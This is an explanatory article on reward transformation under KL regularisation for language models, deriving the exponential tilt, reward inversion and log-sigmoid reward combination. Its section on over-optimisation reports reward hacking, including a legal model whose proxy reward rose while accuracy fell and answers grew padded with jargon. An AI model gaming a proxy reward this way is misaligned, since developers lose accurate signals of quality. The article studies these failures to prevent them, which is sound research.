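# Reward transformation under KL regularisation: how to obtain a target distribution without reward hacking

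## How a reward steers a model that must stay close to its starting point

A large language model defines a probability distribution, known in reinforcement learning as a policy, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. After the model's main training, developers often want to change the policy so that helpful or correct answers become more likely. They usually do this by giving each response a numerical score, the reward, and adjusting the policy to raise the average reward. They also apply a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the one they started with, the base policy π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this movement, and optimising under the penalty is called KL regularisation.

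Reward transformation means changing the raw score before using it as the reward in this procedure. A designer can stretch the score, cap it or turn it into a pass-or-fail signal, and the optimised model will have a different distribution as a result. That distribution has an exact formula, so the designer can predict the effect of a given reward or solve for the reward that produces a chosen distribution.

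### Where the reward comes from

Most writing tasks have no natural score, so developers collect comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, connects those picks to scores:

P(y beats y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. A reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, and training adjusts it until the formula assigns high probability to the annotators' choices. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change how well the reward model fits the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton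 (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had to recentre each reward model so that the starting policy's average score was zero before they could compare the scores.

Annotators' choices are noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which annotators agreed only 68% of the time in one and 72% in the other. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) simulated such annotators with the Bradley–Terry formula, and about a third of the 300,000 labels contradicted the underlying scores. Developers therefore optimise a proxy reward, a learned stand-in for what people want, and it can be wrong.

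### The objective and its exact solution

For a given prompt, the optimiser looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where the average runs over responses y drawn from π, and

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

is the average log-ratio between the new policy and the base policy, again over the new policy's own responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The number β > 0 is the regularisation strength, and its inverse 1/β is the reward strength. A response that the new policy favours and the base policy almost never produces is expensive, and one that the base policy cannot produce at all costs infinitely much.

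Korbak and colleagues explain that the KL penalty is needed even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, and a model that can give only one response is a poor one, however good that response is. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026. Some leave it out, but Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) argue in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that the KL-regularised objective also models those cases, because training begins at the base policy and rarely runs to convergence, which keeps the result fairly close to the base policy.

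The maximiser has a closed form. Define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), summed over all responses y

This distribution is the exponential tilt of the base policy. Each response's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, exp(r/β), and divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. The normaliser Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the base policy. It depends on the prompt, the reward function and β, but is the same for every response to that prompt.

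To see that the tilt is optimal, take logarithms of its definition and rearrange:

r(x,y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Put this in place of the reward in J. The terms in log π_ref cancel against those in the penalty, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_r)

The first term does not depend on π, so maximising J means minimising the second KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the unique maximiser is π_r and the maximum of J is β·log Z. The algebra is the same for any reward. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, write out this identity for the special case where the reward is the model's own log-probability. The tilt then raises the base policy to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalises it, which makes likely answers more likely.

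*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has two possible answers to a political question, a left-leaning one with base probability 0.9 and a neutral one with base probability 0.1. The user prefers the neutral answer, so it gets a reward of 2 and the left-leaning answer gets 1. With β = 1, Z is about 3.19 and log Z is about 1.16.

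| Policy | Probability of the neutral answer | Average reward | KL from π_ref (nats) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| Always neutral | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

The optimiser has done its job perfectly, and the user still gets the answer they dislike about three times in four.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilt as the posterior. This reading is useful in practice because it separates choosing which distribution the model should have from getting the model to have it. People tend to conflate these two tasks, but either can fail even when the other succeeds.

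### Three rules for anyone choosing a reward

Adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward does not change the optimal policy. If r becomes r + f(x), every term and Z are multiplied by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot determine f(x), but the optimal policy does not depend on it. Only the differences between rewards for the same prompt matter, so if a prompt has two possible answers, rewards of 0 and 1 have the same effect as 100 and 101.

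Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c is the same as dividing β by c, since only the ratio r/β appears in the tilt. A reward model whose scores spread twice as widely steers twice as hard at the same setting of β. (Readers who go to the papers should check the symbol: Aouad and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.)

The odds between two responses change by the exponential of their reward difference over β:

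π_r(y₁|x)/π_r(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]·exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β)

Because Z cancels, the odds between two responses don't depend on any other response. If two responses earn the same reward, they keep their original odds. Nicolicioiu and colleagues use this property to explain why an ideal reinforcement learner does not by itself favour one correct solution over another. In the political example, the base odds are 9 to 1 against the neutral answer. With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 reduces them to 9/e, or about 3.3 to 1. Even odds would take a gap of β·log 9, roughly 2.2β. Offsetting a strong habit in the base policy therefore takes a large reward gap, but the user's actual preference may be mild.

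Wang and colleagues therefore replace the rewards 1 and 2 with 0 and 3. The neutral answer's probability rises to 0.69, and the user's average utility, on the original scale, rises from 1.23 to 1.69. The KL divergence also rises, from 0.07 nats to about 1.00. The example is a little too simple for the use they make of it, though. By the shift and scale rules, a gap of 3 at β = 1 is equivalent to a gap of 1 at β = 1/3, so with only two responses, any transformation that keeps their order is equivalent to changing β. A transformation needs at least three responses to do something that changing β cannot, such as lifting two good answers by the same amount over a bad one.

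### Who sets the reward and who responds to it

In the example, the reward provider has a utility u, the score it wants to be high on average, and chooses a delivered reward r, which may differ from u. The optimiser takes r as given and returns the tilt π_r. Wang and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here the provider) commits first and a follower (the language model) makes its best reply. The provider knows exactly how the model will reply to any r, so it can choose r with that reply in mind. In practice u is itself a learned estimate, and if it is a bad one, a provider who plans well will efficiently steer the model to the wrong distribution.

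In practice, methods only approximate the tilted distribution, because nobody can sum over all possible responses to compute Z. Training-time methods change the model's weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, samples responses, scores them and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Decoding-time methods keep the weights fixed and steer the model as it writes. ARGS, one of the two decoding methods that Wang and colleagues study, takes the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) under the base model, scores the text so far with each candidate appended, and adds the reward divided by β to the candidate's log-probability. The greedy version then picks the candidate with the highest total. A more direct approach is to sample a large pool of responses and reweight them. Aouad and colleagues did this with 8,192 responses per prompt, which is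 practical for an experiment but takes far too much computation for a product.

All of these methods aim at the same π_r, so a result about which reward is best applies to each method only as far as that method reaches π_r. A method can fail to make any progress towards it. In two of the settings that Wang and colleagues tried, for example, the other decoding method, Controlled Decoding, did no better than the base model even on the untransformed reward. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same target well outside chat models, for generators of images, text and protein structures.

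### Two ways to push too hard

Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while quality by an independent measure falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. Of its answers, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also gained citations and legal jargon, and grew by an average of 86 words.

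The odds rule shows how this happens even when the proxy looks sound at first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case with three outputs, whose base probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true quality with a spurious feature and scores the third output highest. Proxy and quality agree on the responses the base policy normally gives, because the third output rarely appears. But the base policy favours the best output over the third by only 24.5 to 1. A reward gap of 3.2β makes the two equally likely, so at a low enough β the worst output becomes the most common.

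In over-steering, by contrast, the model moves so far from the base policy that its text degenerates and even the proxy reward falls. For example, a decoder with the reward strength set too high might repeat one approving phrase until it reaches its length limit, and the reward model would give the result a low score. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the usual signs of optimisation that has gone wrong.

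The exact tilt cannot produce that fall in the proxy score. As 1/β grows, the average delivered reward under π_r changes at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which is never negative. So when the proxy score drops, the method is no longer following the tilt. In token-by-token decoding, a plausible cause is that the reward model was trained on complete responses but has to score partial ones. Reward hacking can occur even when the method follows the tilt exactly, because the fault lies in the reward.

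### What is known about over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of reward overoptimisation in 2022. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are fitted constants. In their setup, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though they warned that this could depend heavily on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted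 the same curve to methods that train directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

How far it is safe to optimise a proxy reward depends on the data used to train it. In newer, more precise work, Aouad and colleagues show that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the base policy risks fitting only the proxy's errors. Because the useful budget grows with log M, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested, only about doubles it. Their proof assumes normally distributed rewards,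 and their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and reweighted samples in place of trained policies. The form of the law is therefore better supported than any particular budget calculated from it.

The pattern persists with current models and newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap language model as a judge to mark each answer against a checklist. On separate test questions, that judge's score rose to 72%. A stronger judge's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined for the rest of the 600 steps. Yang and colleagues base their argument on the curves moving in opposite directions, because the gap between the scores could just mean that one judge is stricter.

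A decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere ranks responses as the true reward does. By the shift rule, it also produces the same tilt. Errors do harm when they favour some responses to a prompt over others, and they do most harm on responses that the base policy rarely gives, where annotators have had the least chance to correct them.

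## Working backwards from a target distribution to a reward

The exponential tilt turns a reward into a distribution. A reward provider who already knows which distribution the model should have needs the calculation the other way round. Call the target distribution p. Rearranging the tilt for the reward, with p as the optimum, gives

r(x,y) = β·log(p(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

The reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability should change, plus c(x), which by the shift rule can be any function of the prompt. A response that should become twice as common needs a reward about 0.69β higher than a response to the same prompt whose probability should stay the same.

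The reward that has p as its exact optimum is unique up to a term that depends only on the prompt. If r and r′ both have this optimum, then exp(r/β)/Z equals exp(r′/β)/Z′ for every response the base policy can give, so r − r′ = β·log(Z/Z′), which is the same for every response to a given prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) treats rewards that differ in this way as equivalent, and proves that every such class contains a reward of the form β·log(π/π_ref) for some model π.

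### An example with three answers

Suppose a model answers a question at length 70% of the time, in a paragraph 20% of the time and in one line 10% of the time. The provider wants 40%, 30% and 30%, and the optimiser uses β = 0.5.

| Answer | Base probability | Target probability | Log-ratio | Reward, with the lowest set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
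| Short | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.83 |

The medium and short answers have the same target probability, but the short one needs a much higher reward because the base policy produces it half as often. These rewards measure how far each probability has to move, not how good each answer is.

The reward range needed to reach a target is β times the spread of its log-ratios, here 0.5 × 1.66 = 0.83. The spread can be much larger, since raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 30% takes a log-ratio of about 19.5. A provider with a cap on reward size therefore cannot reach every target.

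The formula also applies to models that nobody trained with a reward. For any pair of models π and π_ref, β·log(π/π_ref) is a reward for which π is optimal. Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. The c(x) term cancels, so developers can fit the policy directly to the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found the method at least as effective as the usual two-stage procedure.

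### What the formula assumes

The base policy must already give some probability to every response in the target, because a reward can only multiply a probability and so cannot raise it from zero. Language models give almost any string a tiny probability, so in practice the problem is that the required reward may be very large. Conversely, no finite reward can reduce a positive probability to zero. Korbak and colleagues consider a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise talk as before. Its target keeps the base proportions among clean responses, so those all share one reward, while any response with a curse in it gets minus infinity. A large finite gap between the two rewards has nearly the same effect. At β = 0.5, a gap of 5 cuts the odds of a curse by a factor of about 22,000.

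The provider needs p and π_ref only up to a constant factor for each prompt, since c(x) absorbs the logarithm of that factor. This helps because, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, a target can typically be computed only up to such a factor.

Suppose a developer filters samples from the base policy, keeping each response with probability A(x,y). The kept responses follow a distribution proportional to π_ref·A, so the formula gives r = β·log A + c, and the developer doesn't need to know the overall fraction kept. For example, a filter that keeps half of the good answers and a tenth of the bad ones is equivalent to giving good answers a reward β·log 5 higher. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, prove this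 equivalence for filters whose decisions may also depend on the other samples in the batch. They apply it to diffusion models, which generate images and molecules by removing noise in steps. The usual KL penalty is impractical for these models because nobody can compute the probability of a finished output, but training on filtered samples applies an equivalent penalty without computing it. In their molecule experiments, the filter drops unstable molecules and keeps one copy of each duplicate, which amounts to a higher reward for rarer structures.

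Decoding methods need a version for single tokens. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the reward for a token as β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two models, plus any function of the text so far. The log-ratios of the tokens sum to the log-ratio of the whole response. The free term now varies between partial responses, but it cancels if the method renormalises at every token. A method that adds up rewards over whole responses would favour partial responses with large free terms.

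The formula also relies on the less secure assumptions that the provider knows β and that the optimiser reaches its optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that the target may be a distribution that the model cannot represent with any setting of its weights.

### Measuring the distance that remains

Training under this reward comes with a gauge of its own progress. The objective equals a constant minus β times the distance to the optimum, which is now p:

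J(π) = c(x) − β·KL(π‖p)

With the rewards in the example, c is 0.28. J cannot exceed c, and the shortfall divided by β is the remaining distance to the target in nats. A provider who knows the target only up to a constant does not know c, but can still compare two checkpoints, because the change in J divided by −β is the change in distance. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) use this identity in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* to argue that KL-penalised training is already a kind of distribution matching, in which a developer first writes down a target and then trains the model to approximate it.

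For each response sampled from the policy, r − β·log(π/π_ref) equals c − β·log(π/p). Once the policy π matches the target p, this quantity is the same for every response, so if it varies across samples, training is unfinished.

The absence of a spread is weaker evidence. Consider a policy that has lost the short answer and gives long and medium answers in the correct ratio of 4 to 3. Every response it produces shows the same value, but the policy is 0.36 nats from the target and will never give an answer that the provider wanted 30% of the time. KL(π‖p) is "mode-seeking": it averages over the policy's own responses, so dropping part of the target may increase it only modestly. The reverse divergence, KL(p‖π), averages over the target's responses and is infinite for this policy. Zhao and colleagues train a model with that "mass-covering" divergence when they want to find as many kinds of bad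 output as possible in order to suppress them. For a model that only has to give good answers, they consider covering one or several modes potentially acceptable. That is reasonable for many uses, but not for a provider who chose the target for its variety.

### When the optimiser's β is not the provider's

Suppose the provider computes the reward for β, but the optimiser uses β′. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref^(1−s)·p^s, where s = β/β′, and it equals the target p when s = 1. If β′ is larger than β, the policy ends up between the base policy and the target, and if β′ is smaller, it moves past the target. The table shows both errors for the three answers, with J calculated at the intended β of 0.5.

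| Policy | Long, medium, short | Average reward | KL from π_ref (nats) | J | KL to the target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Optimiser uses 1 | 0.56, 0.26, 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Optimiser uses 0.5 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Optimiser uses 0.25 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Halving β from its intended value makes the model overshoot the target by about as much as it fell short before training. The average reward more than triples, so a provider who watched only that number would think the run had gone very well. Doubling β does much less damage here. A model that falls short of the target can at worst stay at the base policy, whereas one that overshoots can end up giving only short answers.

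The effective β can differ from the one set in a configuration file. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt and, in its original form, divides their rewards by their standard deviation. If the KL penalty sits outside that division, the effective β is the stated β times the standard deviation. The rewards in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.29 under the base policy, so a stated β of 0.5 would initially act like 0.14. The error can also be in the opposite direction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that proximal policy optimisation, another standard algorithm, restrains each update in addition to applying the stated penalty. This slows the approach to the optimum, so a run that stops early will end nearer the base policy than the stated β implies.

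Some developers also change the reference model during training. With reference resets, they pause every so often, replace the reference in the KL penalty with the current policy, and carry on. If each round reaches its optimum, a round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) once more, and after k rounds the model has the distribution

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(k·r(x,y)/β)

which is the tilt for β/k. In the example, one round at β = 0.5 reaches the target and a second round produces exactly the overshoot in the last row of the table.

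Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive this result and test whether it holds in real training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and judged it with a larger gold reward model. One run used resets with β = 0.3 and another used a fixed reference with β = 0.06, so the two should have the same optimum after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar at about that point, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Lowering β each round to match the optimum under resets helped somewhat, but still did not do as well as resets. The exact analysis therefore roughly describes how strongly training optimises the proxy, but doesn't fully predict the policy that results.

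Ackermann and colleagues think that long rounds let the model settle in flatter regions, where small changes to its weights barely alter the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. The benefit may not generalise. On summaries, resets raised the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers from 62% to 78%. On a set of general instructions, they beat a fixed KL penalty for only one of three model sizes, by half a percentage point.

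A provider can also measure the effective β after training. By the odds rule, it equals the difference between two responses' rewards divided by the difference between their values of log(π/π_ref). For the long and short answers in the last row of the table, this gives 0.83/3.32 = 0.25. If different pairs of responses give very different values of β, the policy is not a tilt under this reward at any β, so adjusting β will not fix the mismatch.

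### Training as an update on evidence

In the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues, inverting the tilt means finding the evidence that would justify updating from the base policy to the target. In the example, the prior odds of a short answer against a long one are 1 to 7 and the target odds are 3 to 4, so the evidence must favour the short answer by a factor of 5.25. Multiplying the logarithm of 5.25 by β gives the reward difference of 0.83 found earlier. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* explains, a strong penalty makes the update modest, while a very weak one makes the evidence count as nearly certain.

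On this view, each reference reset takes the last posterior as the new prior and then counts the same evidence again. Because a learned reward model is a noisy measurement, counting it repeatedly gives it far too much weight.

The reading also explains what training does when it cannot reach the target. Variational inference, a standard statistical technique, replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a manageable family. KL-penalised training does the same, and its family is the set of distributions the weights can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof for an agent's whole sequence of states, notes that the mathematics is identical to the argument that justifies variational inference. Decoding-time methods correspond to the other main way of handling a posterior, which is to sample from it. The simplest of them discards an unacceptable response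 and tries again.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reading offers little help in choosing settings such as β. They also note that it does not explain why earlier work found that the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

### Targets for the whole body of responses

Some aims concern no single response. A developer might want half of a model's stories to mention a female character, and no one story can satisfy or violate that. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, handle such aims by constraining averages. Each constraint has a feature φ(y), for instance 1 if the text mentions a female character and 0 otherwise, and a required average, here 0.5. Many distributions meet the constraints, so they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the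 base policy. When all the constraints concern averages of this kind, it normally has the form

p(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …)

The λ values are found by drawing a large batch of texts from the base policy, weighting each text by the exponential factor, and adjusting λ until the weighted averages match the required ones. A model π is then trained to fit p by minimising KL(p‖π).

With a KL penalty, a reward can express such constraints even though it scores one text at a time. The inversion formula gives the reward β·(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …), and tilting the base policy by this reward produces exactly p. In their work on distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues claim that reward maximisation cannot express these constraints because a reward scores texts individually, which is too strong when there is a KL penalty. Suppose the base policy mentions a female character in 20% of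 its stories and the target is 50%. The odds must rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so λ is log 4 and every story that mentions one gets a bonus of about 1.39β. This bonus can't be chosen by looking at stories one by one, because it depends on how often the base policy already mentions female characters, and a base policy with a different rate needs a different bonus.

Targets of this kind require an accurate β. If the optimiser uses half the intended value, the factor of 4 becomes 16 and the share of stories with a female character rises to 80%. Overshooting on an ordinary quality score at least produces more of something the provider asked for, but here 80% is as far from the required 50% as the original 20% was.

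### The power distribution

Proposed targets include distributions based on the probability that an answer is good enough, a uniform distribution over all good answers, and the distribution of the best of several samples. The simplest target, the power distribution, requires no judgement of quality. It is the base policy raised to a power α and renormalised. Rewarding log π_ref produces this target with α = 1 + 1/β. With α = 2, base probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. For any other α above 1, the inversion formula gives the reward as β·(α − 1)·log π_ref(y|x).

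The log-probability has to come from the frozen base model. If it came from the current policy instead, the reward would change as the policy changed, and for any β of 1 or less the optimal policy would always give the same response.

Lowering the temperature during decoding raises each next-token probability to the power α. This takes less computation than sampling from the power distribution, but Tomihari and Sato show that it gives a different result. Suppose two opening words are equally likely, and one has a single possible continuation while the other has ten equally likely ones. Per-token sharpening at α = 2 leaves the opening words equally likely. The power distribution squares the probabilities of whole responses, which are 0.5 for the single continuation and 0.05 for each of the ten, so it favours the opening word with the single continuation by 10 to 1. In general, the gap between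 the two methods depends on how spread out the text after each candidate token would be, and a decoder that looks only at the next token does not have that information.

Tomihari and Sato also work out when sharpening improves the answers. The gain in true reward depends on the covariance between the true reward and log π_ref under the power distribution, so sharpening helps where the model's more probable answers also tend to be better. This is often the case on reasoning tasks. They found that a model trained on samples from the power distribution could match or beat sampling from that distribution directly, with far less computation per answer. When the model's most probable answer to a question is wrong, sharpening makes that mistake more frequent.

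## Rewarding the probability that an answer is good enough

The power distribution ignores quality, but a provider with a reward model can bring it into the target by aiming for the responses the base policy would give if it gave only good ones. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, worked out the reward for this target. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who wrote about the Stackelberg game.)

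### Deriving the reward

Suppose a judge reads response y to prompt x and finds it either good or not, and let g(x,y) be the probability of "good". As with filtered samples, the good responses from the base policy have a distribution proportional to π_ref(y|x)·g(x,y). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues add an exponent to control the strength of the steering:

p(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·g(x,y)^(1/β)

The inversion formula then gives the reward as log g(x,y). At β = 1, the target is the base policy conditioned on a good response. A lower β makes the standard stricter. At β = 0.05, the target is the base policy weighted by g²⁰, up to normalisation, where g²⁰ is the probability that twenty independent judges would all find the response good. A provider who wants ordinary conditioning at that β has to use 0.05·log g as the reward instead.

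A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't directly give the probability that a response is good. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues therefore pick a reference answer for each prompt and count a response as good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. Let s be the raw Bradley–Terry score and s_ref the score of the reference. The Bradley–Terry formula makes the probability of that preference σ(s − s_ref), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) is the sigmoid function. The delivered reward is therefore

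r(x,y) = log σ(s(x,y) − s_ref(x))

| Score minus reference score | Chance of beating the reference | Delivered reward | Extra reward per extra point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 11.9% | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88.1% | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98.2% | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column is the slope of the transformation, which equals the chance that the reference would win. Raising the original reward by one point adds nearly one point to the transformed reward when the response is far below the reference, but almost nothing when it is far above.

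For example, suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has 99.9%. Their raw scores are 4.60 and 6.91 points above the reference, so at β = 1 the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second against the first by exp(2.31), or about 10. The transformed reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues argue that if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably. For poor responses, the two rewards have nearly the same effect. If one response has a 1% chance of beating the reference and another has 10%, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second against the first by 11, and the transformed reward multiplies them by 10.

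The reference score must be subtracted, a step known as centring, because comparisons do not fix the zero point of the scores. If two responses have scores of 0 and 2, the log-sigmoid without centring multiplies the odds of the better one by 1.76 at β = 1. Adding 10 to both scores reduces that factor to 1.00004, and subtracting 10 raises it to 7.39. How strongly the reward favours the better response would therefore be arbitrary and would vary from prompt to prompt. Centring prevents this because s − s_ref stays the same when a constant is added to both scores.

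Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also tested centring and the log-sigmoid separately on helpfulness. Centring alone made no difference, as the shift rule predicts, and the log-sigmoid alone did worse than the raw score.

### Adding rewards as a logical AND

Developers usually want several properties at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and they often combine the reward models in a weighted sum of raw scores. A very high score on one property can then make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues instead condition the base policy on a response being good in every respect. If the judgements are independent, the probability of passing all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the reward is

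r(x,y) = log σ(s₁ − s₁,ref) + log σ(s₂ − s₂,ref) + …

In their example, a balanced response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while a lopsided one has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The raw scores, measured relative to the references, add up to 4.39 for both responses, so using their sum as the reward leaves the relative odds of the two responses unchanged. The chance of beating the reference on both properties is 81% for the balanced response and about 45% for the lopsided one. At β = 1, the transformed sum therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the balanced response by about 1.8.

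The formula assumes that the two judgements are independent for any given response. Across responses, more helpful ones may still tend to be less harmless. The example hardly depends on this assumption. However the two judgements are related, the balanced response passes both tests 80–90% of the time and the lopsided one 44–45% of the time, so the balanced response is between 1.78 and 2.05 times as likely to pass both. The assumption matters more for borderline responses. A response with a 50% chance of passing each test could pass both anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time, and the formula assumes 25%. If two reward models mostly measure the same quality, adding their rewards counts that quality twice, which is like halving β for it.

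Wang, Nagpal and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights, because they see no clear meaning in a weight, and adjust the references instead. A lower reference for one property makes its reward level off sooner, so more of the optimisation goes towards improving the other. Weights do have a natural interpretation here, though, since giving harmlessness a weight of 2 amounts to requiring two independent judges to find the response harmless.

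Combining objectives remains difficult with newer models. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested nine methods of combining objectives while training models to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, eight of the nine made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, only the plain linear sum reduced accuracy in this way, and the method that had failed to learn failed again. Lu and Jiang prove that a small KL-regularised step improves an objective if that objective's score covaries positively with the combined reward.

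The nine methods do not include the log-sigmoid sum, but its slopes should help with this problem. In the lopsided response above, an extra point on the weak property raises the sum by 0.55, compared with 0.01 for the strong one. This pushes the covariance in favour of the neglected objective, but doesn't guarantee that it is positive, since the model's most accurate answers may also be its longest.

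### The original experiments

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used public datasets of human comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model based on T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, and the other half for reinforcement learning. To obtain the base policy, they fine-tuned PaLM-2-XXS, a very small version of Google's PaLM 2, on the preferred helpful responses. They then ran proximal policy optimisation for 20,000 steps at a range of β values.

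For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal, some variant of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the base policy's scores on the same prompt. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation. They assumed scores follow a normal distribution, so these two numbers are enough to calculate any percentile.

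Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used two judges to compare the tuned models with the base policy. One was a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the original reward model. It counted a win when a response scored above the 85th percentile of base-policy responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was a larger PaLM 2 model, prompted to choose between a tuned response and a random base-policy response, with the order reversed in half the trials. With both judges, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the untransformed reward at every level of KL divergence. The PaLM 2 result is stronger evidence because that judge was not trained on those comparisons, whereas the T5 judge was and probably shares some of the original reward model's errors.

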